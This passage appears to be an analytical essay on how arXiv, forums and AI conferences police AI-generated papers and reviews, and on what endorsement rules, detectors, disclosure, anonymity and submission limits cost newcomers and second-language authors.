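| No unchecked AI output | Careful checking of references and text |

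arXiv's language rule is easy to satisfy. According to Slator, a translation news service, the server accepts automated translations that are faithful to the original.

The rule arXiv introduced in late 2025 for surveys and position papers is much more demanding, because it requires them to pass peer review before they can be posted. Position papers argue for a view and surveys summarise other people's research, so someone without much computing power can write either. Language models have also made both easy to mass-produce. The rule applies to professors and newcomers alike, but an author whose paper has already passed peer review has less need of a preprint server. An unknown author with an argument about AI risk has to persuade reviewers first or post it on a forum.

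arXiv's endorsement rules treat newcomers differently from other authors. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that until January 2026, an email address from a reputable institution was enough for a first submission. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says the change is a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

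The change to arXiv's endorsement rule removed an exemption for newcomers with an institutional affiliation. Authors without one already needed an endorser. But a doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, and people with an institutional email address can also qualify automatically if they have co-authored a paper already on arXiv. The rule now depends less on having an institution and more on knowing someone, which helps neither an independent researcher nor a student in a department where nobody uses arXiv.

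In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says that arXiv's endorsement system puts some groups at a disadvantage. The letter proposes letting unendorsed authors submit papers provisionally for review by arXiv's staff. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". People without an endorsement can still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals, as arXiv generally points out, but arXiv is where other researchers look.

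arXiv also suspends people for careless use of AI. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. A moderator must document the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, says Particle News, and authors can appeal. After the suspension, they may post only papers that have already passed peer review. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

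This rule also makes authors responsible for their text but doesn't require them to write it themselves. TNW, a technology news site, describes the principle as responsibility for every word of a paper. An author who had a model translate a paper from Portuguese and then checked it meets that standard, even if the English sounds AI-generated. The evidence is also easier to dispute than a detector score, because anyone can look up whether a reference exists. The penalty is still harsher for outsiders, who may find it harder to get the peer-reviewed acceptance they need before posting again.

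### One rule for everyone or stricter rules for newcomers

Applying the same rule to everyone prevents moderators from excusing in friends what they would punish in strangers. LessWrong's moderators listed uneven enforcement as a fault of their old policy, and they have also seen respected users misjudge their own AI-assisted writing. But an equal rule ignores what moderators know of an author's earlier work, which gives them good reason to trust the next post. Nanda's reaction also shows that a strict general rule could drive away people whom readers want to hear from.

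The case for stricter treatment of newcomers rests on how many of their posts are AI-generated. Suppose AI generates three-quarters of first posts but only one in twenty posts by established users, and a detector catches 95% of AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Out of 1,000 first posts, it flags about 712 AI-generated posts and 2 or 3 human ones, so fewer than 1% of flags are wrong. Out of 1,000 posts by established users, it flags about 48 AI-generated posts and 9 or 10 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. With these invented figures, a site can reasonably reject first posts on a flag alone and have a person check flagged posts by established users.

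Even correctly identifying a post as AI-generated reveals little about the research behind it. An established author who had a model write up original work can point to earlier posts, or may know a moderator who will take a second look. A newcomer needs an accepted post to start building that record.

Requiring endorsement can stop someone from creating hundreds of false accounts, because each would need a real researcher's support. But it can also block an honest person with no contacts, who can't get that support by improving the paper, whereas an author whose references are wrong can correct them.

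No one knows how many good newcomers these rules exclude. Researchers could estimate the number roughly for LessWrong, which publishes a list of its rejections. They could mix rejected first posts with accepted ones, rewrite them all in a similar style, and ask specialists to rate the ideas without knowing which posts had been accepted. arXiv's endorsement rule is harder to study this way, because authors who never find an endorser have no paper on the server to rate.

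## Safeguards and what they cost outsiders

arXiv and the forums protect their moderators mainly by being stricter with people they don't know. Conferences and journals have tried a wider range of safeguards, from hidden text in PDFs to limits on how many papers one person may submit. They have published little evidence on most of these, and some of the costs fall on authors who broke no rule.

### Bans with enforcement

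The best-documented attempt to enforce a ban is ICML's in 2026. The organisers hid text in the PDFs to make language models include two telltale phrases in a review. According to Agarwal and colleagues, they drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000.

There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so a person is very unlikely to use the right one by accident. If every human-written review contained seven phrases from the list, which make 21 pairs, the chance of even one false match across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban would be about 1 in 13,000. The organisers' figure is 1 in 10,000. People also checked every flag, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

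ICML deleted the 795 reviews that contained the phrases. Of the 506 people who wrote them, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review in order to submit a paper. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 reviewers had no active paper at stake. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference records the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals.

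The rejections also affected co-authors. At ICML's average of about three authors per paper, the 497 papers had some 1,500 authors, of whom about 1,100 had not broken the ban as far as ICML knew. Losing one paper matters less to a large laboratory than to a doctoral student, who may have submitted only one. Teams of newcomers with nobody qualified to review did not face this risk, but newcomers who had found an established co-author did, and a student can hardly check how a professor writes reviews.

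The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook has a milder penalty for late reviews. Soon after submission, the conference tells co-authors which of them are reviewers. If one of these reviewers is late, none of the co-authors can see their paper's reviews until that person finishes or the reply period has two days left. NeurIPS reserves desk rejection for gross negligence.

ICML's method rarely accuses the wrong person, but it misses most people who break the ban. ICML caught 4.6% of the about 10,900 main-track reviewers under the ban breaking it. In the later survey, which excluded those reviewers, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. If that figure is typical, ICML caught fewer than one in five rule-breakers, and the true share is lower if some respondents hid their use. Kim and colleagues report that several respondents praised the method but thought it was already obsolete.

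### Letting authors and reviewers choose the rule

ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the conference offered two rules to accommodate the ways reviewers already work and to respect authors who do not want anyone to feed their papers to a model.

People who choose a ban should be more likely to obey it. Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had asked for the ban, and 47.4% when the reviewer had accepted either policy and been assigned the ban. However, the first group may already have been less interested in using AI. Letting reviewers choose also did not ensure that they followed the permissive policy, since 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under it admitted to at least one prohibited use.

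Rules restrain conscientious reviewers. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% mentioned compliance with the policy. Some respondents concluded that unenforceable rules mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors."

ICML let authors demand reviews under the conservative policy, which barred reviewers from using a language model, only if they were willing to review under it themselves. Second-language authors who needed a model to word their reviews in English therefore couldn't make this demand. First-time authors who weren't qualified to review could make it without taking on that obligation. Results from ICML's trial suggest that, on average, the choice makes little difference to a paper's chances of acceptance.

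*The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) notes that many journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools, but that the publisher PLOS lets reviewers use AI to translate or edit their own comments. The bans are partly meant to keep unpublished work confidential. The PLOS exception helps second-language reviewers without exposing the manuscript.

### Disclosure

Conferences differ on what authors must disclose. NeurIPS doesn't ask main-track authors to document help with editing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a statement on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must disclose that a model translated their paper, even if they wrote every word themselves in another language. ICLR only recommends disclosing that a model drafted parts of the paper or edited it for readability, so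 an author fluent in English can have a model draft the introduction without saying so. The statement can also reveal to reviewers, who aren't supposed to know the authors' identities, that someone on the team writes in another language.

People may not answer disclosure questions honestly. One academic told the Organization Science AI Task Force, "Generic disclosure boxes are theater." Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own, though most of them were presumably not researchers.

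An author who cares only about getting a paper accepted will disclose AI use if

*d* < *q* × *s*

where *d* is the expected penalty for disclosing, *q* is the chance that organisers discover undisclosed use, and *s* is the penalty if they do. If organisers discover one case in five, *s* has to be more than five times *d*. Nobody seems to have measured *d* in a real peer review process, but organisers can lower it by keeping the statement from reviewers, or by telling reviewers not to hold it against the paper.

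Reviewers face similar incentives. PREreview, a website for open reviews of preprints, expanded its AI policy on 29 October 2026. Sansing (2026) says in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site wants to show readers when someone has used AI "without being punitive". PREreview labels a review with declared AI use an "AI-supported review", puts it in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Reviewers may never give a model a whole preprint and ask it for a review. Failing to declare AI use breaks the site's code of conduct, and staff investigate suspicious patterns, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time.

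A newcomer who reviews preprints to build a record gets no ORCID credit for a review that honestly declares AI use. PREreview doesn't require a declaration from reviewers who use AI to polish only a few sentences, because it worries that declaring would bias readers against people writing in a second language. But reviewers must declare AI use if a model translates or polishes the whole review. The site invites them to publish in their own language instead. This preserves their own words, which readers can translate, but fewer people may read the review.

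Besides a declaration, ICLR asks reviewers for their original assessment and their exchanges with the model as evidence. Authors never see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it. ICLR treats an AI-written "original", or a large mismatch between the original and the final review, as misrepresentation, and may reject all the reviewer's own papers. A second-language reviewer can use the original to show that they formed their judgment before using AI to polish the wording. QIP, a quantum information conference, has a lighter rule. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* asks reviewers to describe on the review form the nature and extent of their AI use, and to verify any AI analysis they rely on.

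### Detectors that trigger a human check

In November 2025, authors began sharing reviews from ICLR 2026 that looked machine-written. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model couldn't read its figures, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. The same post describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated.

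ICLR (2025) responded that it would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to check, and would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. It threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews. Authors who received such reviews could confidentially send their evidence to the area chairs. A newcomer with nobody to ask may not know about this option, or may fear annoying the people who will decide on the paper.

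ICLR later said it had asked area chairs to treat a flag from both of its detectors as one sign of a review's quality. It also ran software that looked up every paper's references in several databases and on the web. The software wrongly flagged many real references, including some with non-English titles that authors had translated into English. An area chair therefore checked each flagged reference, and the program chairs checked it again, so at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected papers with references confirmed to be made up, but let authors appeal.

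Without the human checks, the reference software would have put authors who cite work in other languages at particular risk. ICLR has not said how many flags were wrong or how many appeals succeeded, so we can't tell how well the checks worked. Human checks can also fail if an area chair trusts the detector's flag too much.

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers used a detector with much less room for human judgment. Its policy allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) says that AI-generated text makes reviewers pay the cost of checking it, and that delegating the writing of an argumentative paper brings little benefit. The chairs used the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged, together with other information about its authors:

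| Share of passages flagged | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several sole-authored submissions, at least one of them above 80%, or had another desk rejection | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
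| 80% to 90% | None | Authors had to show how they had used AI | 123 |

The chairs tested Pangram on 159 whole papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness in computing held before ChatGPT's release. It flagged fewer than half of the passages in each paper. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags half or more of a paper written without AI, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

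The evidence on edited papers is thinner. The chairs had a model edit ten passages in different ways. Pangram flagged none after proofreading or light copy-editing, but zero out of ten is consistent with a true flagging rate of up to 26% per passage. The chairs classed translation as "borderline permissible", but a translated paper with at least 90% of its passages flagged was rejected without appeal.

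The condition on sole authorship mainly affects people without collaborators. Someone with two sole-authored papers, one of which scored 85%, lost the chance to explain, while a team with the same score and no other desk rejection could send evidence. Submitting several papers alone may be a sign of mass production, but it is also normal for an independent researcher. According to NeurIPS, the same track reviewed each desk rejection in two independent passes in 2025 and considered creating a public appeals process.

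In this track, an author with 60% of passages flagged was safe from the 50% rule only if they had declared AI use.

### Hiding identity from people and models

Anonymous review seems to help authors at less prestigious institutions when their identities stay hidden. Ibrahim and colleagues found that these authors' disadvantage near ICLR's acceptance threshold almost vanished when no preprint had revealed who they were. However, Blank's trial at an economics journal suggested that anonymity may hurt foreign and non-academic authors.

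Anonymity can also fail for thousands of papers at once. In November 2025, someone exploited a flaw in the OpenReview website and circulated the names behind more than 10,000 ICLR papers. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed. ICLR reset every score to what it was before authors replied, ended the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have turned out. Authors who had already persuaded a reviewer to raise a score now depended on the new chair to see why. ICLR says acceptances matched reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

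Conferences also differ in what they reveal after the decision. ICLR publishes authors' names even when a paper is rejected or withdrawn, because its chairs think people who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to stand behind their work in public. NeurIPS gives authors two weeks after a rejection to choose whether to publish the paper with their names. A public rejection matters little to a professor with fifty papers, but it may be the first thing an employer finds about a newcomer. NeurIPS's rule avoids this harm but gives authors less reason to hold back weak papers.

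Organisers who run an AI reviewer can delete names and affiliations from the paper, but the model may still find them if it can search the web. Without search, it can't check whether a result is new, so organisers might let it search for related work in a separate step and remove author information from the results. These measures don't control what a human reviewer does with a private chatbot.

Even when reviewers can't see authors' names, the officials who enforce the rules can. The NeurIPS position track used authors' other submissions to decide who could appeal. Officials who judge an author by a pattern of submissions need to check whether that pattern is also common among honest people who work alone.

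### Judging content before prose

A conference can ask reviewers to judge the research first, though they cannot ignore the prose entirely. NeurIPS tells reviewers to comment thoroughly on technical matters and not only on grammar or organisation. A reviewer who says a paper lacks novelty should cite the earlier work, because authors cannot fairly answer a vague objection. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers in its handbook that the author may be a first-year graduate student submitting for the first time.

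Authors at NeurIPS can label their contribution as general, theory, a practical application, a negative result, or a risky idea with preliminary evidence, and reviewers receive guidance for each type. This could help an unusual paper, because reviewers have less excuse to reject an early idea just for lacking large experiments. However, the bar is still high for both risky ideas and negative results, according to the handbook.

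The *ARR Reviewer Guidelines*, from the computational linguistics reviewing service ACL Rolling Review, tell reviewers to be specific and to check that their scores reflect what they have written. A review form could require reviewers to state the paper's main claim, the evidence for it, and the most serious flaw and its location before they score the presentation. An area chair could check those answers against the paper, which is hard to do with a comment like "the contribution is unclear".

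Nobody seems to have tested whether such a form reduces bias against second-language authors. The closest evidence is ICLR's trial of automated feedback, which led more reviewers to revise vague comments but had no clear effect on acceptance. A form can fail if a reviewer has already formed an impression from the prose, or has a model write suitably specific answers. Each extra field takes time, and overloaded reviewers are the most tempted to use a model.

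This safeguard burdens outsiders the least. It should help a sound paper with small grammatical errors, such as missing plurals, but it can't get a paper accepted if reviewers can't follow it.

### Limits on volume

ICLR's limits for 2027 treat newcomers and established authors very differently. A person may appear on at most 20 papers, and only one of those may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer needs at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal in AI or a related field. If authors exceed a limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random, so they have reason to withdraw their weaker ones first.

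The chairs say 20 papers is far more than one person can reasonably contribute to. They chose a loose limit partly to protect junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, so it affects few established researchers. The stricter limit affects independent researchers, newcomers with several rejected papers to resubmit, and established scientists from fields outside the list. ICLR acknowledges most of these drawbacks but argues that less crowded reviewing will help all authors, including newcomers.

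A newcomer can escape the one-paper limit by adding a qualified co-author, which is easy for a student with a supervisor in the field but hard for someone without contacts. Qualified researchers could also help newcomers avoid the limit in exchange for authorship of work they did not do, and ICLR says it is watching for this.

The limit on newcomers' papers would have removed at most about 8% of submissions in 2026, or roughly 1,560 papers. About 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers, some of which would have stayed within the limit. The share may be larger for 2027, but submissions apparently tripled anyway, because the limit doesn't restrict how many people can submit.

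Compulsory reviewing explains why organisers worry about these papers. ICLR's papers received about four reviews each in 2026. For 2027, each paper with a qualified author must come with someone who will review at least three papers. If a different person reviews for each one, and a share *u* of papers have no qualified author, authors supply

3(1 − *u*)

reviews per submission. This is 2.4 if *u* is 20% and 1.8 if it is 40%. Volunteers and authors with several papers, who must review at least six, have to make up the difference. Exempting newcomers is therefore generous to them, but it increases everyone else's workload. ACL Rolling Review has a similar system, in which authors nominate reviewers when they submit.

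ICML's rule on related submissions targets prolific authors and doesn't burden someone with a single submission. ICML treats all of a person's submissions to the 2026 conference as earlier work, so related papers must cite and discuss one another. It may reject all of an author's papers for splitting one piece of research into many.

The *Organization Science* editors suggest that journals consider submission fees, but they don't recommend them or offer data. A fee would discourage people from submitting weak papers, but authors with a lower chance of acceptance would pay more per accepted paper. At $100 per submission, an author with a 25% chance pays $400 per acceptance on average, and one with a 5% chance pays $2,000. A university may pay the fee for its staff, while independent researchers pay it themselves, and $100 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. Journals could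 make each author's first submission of the year free and still discourage mass submission. Endorsement, which arXiv uses, is free, but authors without contacts may be unable to get it.

### Asking authors to show that they understand the work

Organisers who worry that nobody takes responsibility for a paper can ask its authors for evidence that they do. NeurIPS announced on 2 June 2026 that 123 position papers would need such evidence by 15 June. Authors had to supply an online version history with a draft from before they used AI, the text just after the AI's most substantial edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

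The chairs think the burden of proof belongs with authors, because the research community shouldn't be responsible for drawing finer distinctions between careful and careless AI use. Authors know best how they worked, but someone who wrote offline or didn't know that anyone would ask may have no suitable history. NeurIPS said it might consider equivalent evidence, and a draft in the author's first language would be an obvious candidate. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many authors passed.

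A version history shows where the text came from, but an author who wrote every word may still misunderstand the statistics. Asking authors about the work tests their understanding more directly. For example, an official could ask why they left out a dataset, or which result would change if an assumption failed. No large conference seems to have tested such questioning as a condition of review. At 20 minutes per paper, it would take about 8,200 hours for all 24,661 ICML submissions, or about 100 hours for only the 301 position papers that NeurIPS rejected or queried.

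Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged papers have authors who understand them and 40 don't, and that 95% of the first group and 20% of the second answer the organisers' questions well. The organisers would wrongly reject 3 papers and correctly reject 32, whereas rejecting on the flag alone would deny 60 authors a fair review. If the questions are in spoken English and only 80% of the authors who understand their work pass, the organisers would wrongly reject 12 papers. Written questions in the author's own language would prevent many of the extra rejections, but authors could use a model to help with the answers. A short live exchange with an interpreter might be the fairest option for the few papers still in doubt.

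### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Problem | Evidence | Cost in a second language | Cost with a little-known institution or none | Cost to first-time authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced ban | Reviewers who let AI judge | Almost no false alarms at ICML, but most users escaped | No help with wording reviews | None specific | May lose their only paper because of a co-author |
| Choice of rule | Disagreement over AI in reviews | No average effect on acceptance | May have to give up reviews without AI | None specific | Little, if exempt from reviewing |
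| Disclosure | Hidden AI use | Many people conceal it; penalty for honesty unknown | Declaring translation reveals a language background | May add to doubts about unknown authors | May not know what to declare |
| Detector and human check | Careless papers and reviews | ICLR found false alarms in references, but gave no error rate | More flags on translated text and titles | Nobody to advise on an appeal | May not know that they can appeal |
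| Hidden identity | Prestige bias | Smaller gap near ICLR's threshold when names stay hidden | Style still gives clues | Little, though some may lose from anonymity | Public rejection at ICLR |
| Content before prose | Bias against style | No direct trial | Little; likely to benefit | Little | Little |
| Limits on volume | Too few reviewers | ICLR submissions apparently tripled despite limits | Fees weigh more in poorer countries | Harder to find a qualified co-author or pay a fee | One paper at ICLR |
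| Proof of understanding | Papers nobody can defend | No published trial | High if questions are in spoken English | No colleagues to help prepare | May have kept no drafts |

### One flagged paper, handled badly and well

Imagine an engineer in Brazil who works for a city's flood service and has no university post. She has developed a way to predict floods from a few cheap sensors, and this is her first submission to a machine learning conference. She writes the paper in Portuguese, has a model translate it and checks every sentence. She also translates the titles of two Brazilian reports in her references. Pangram flags 93% of the passages, and the conference's software can't find either report.

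In the bad version, the organisers reject the paper automatically and tell her only that it appears to be AI-generated. They allow no appeal, so nobody sees the Portuguese draft on her computer. The conference publishes her name beside the rejected paper. She still doesn't know whether her method works, and the only lesson she can draw is to hide the translation next time.

If the process works well, both flags go to an official who isn't reviewing the paper. The official finds the reports under their Portuguese titles in ten minutes, then uses the submission website to ask the author for her draft and answers to three questions: why she left out the 2022 floods, what happens to the prediction if a sensor fails, and which result she is least sure of. She has ten days and may answer in Portuguese. A committee member who reads Portuguese compares her answers with the draft and clears the paper.

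The reviewers don't see her name, the flags or her statement about translation. They assess her claims and evidence before her prose, as their form requires. Two of them find that she tested the method on only one rainy season, and the area chair rejects the paper, explaining that data from a second season would make her case much stronger. She has that data and resubmits the following year.
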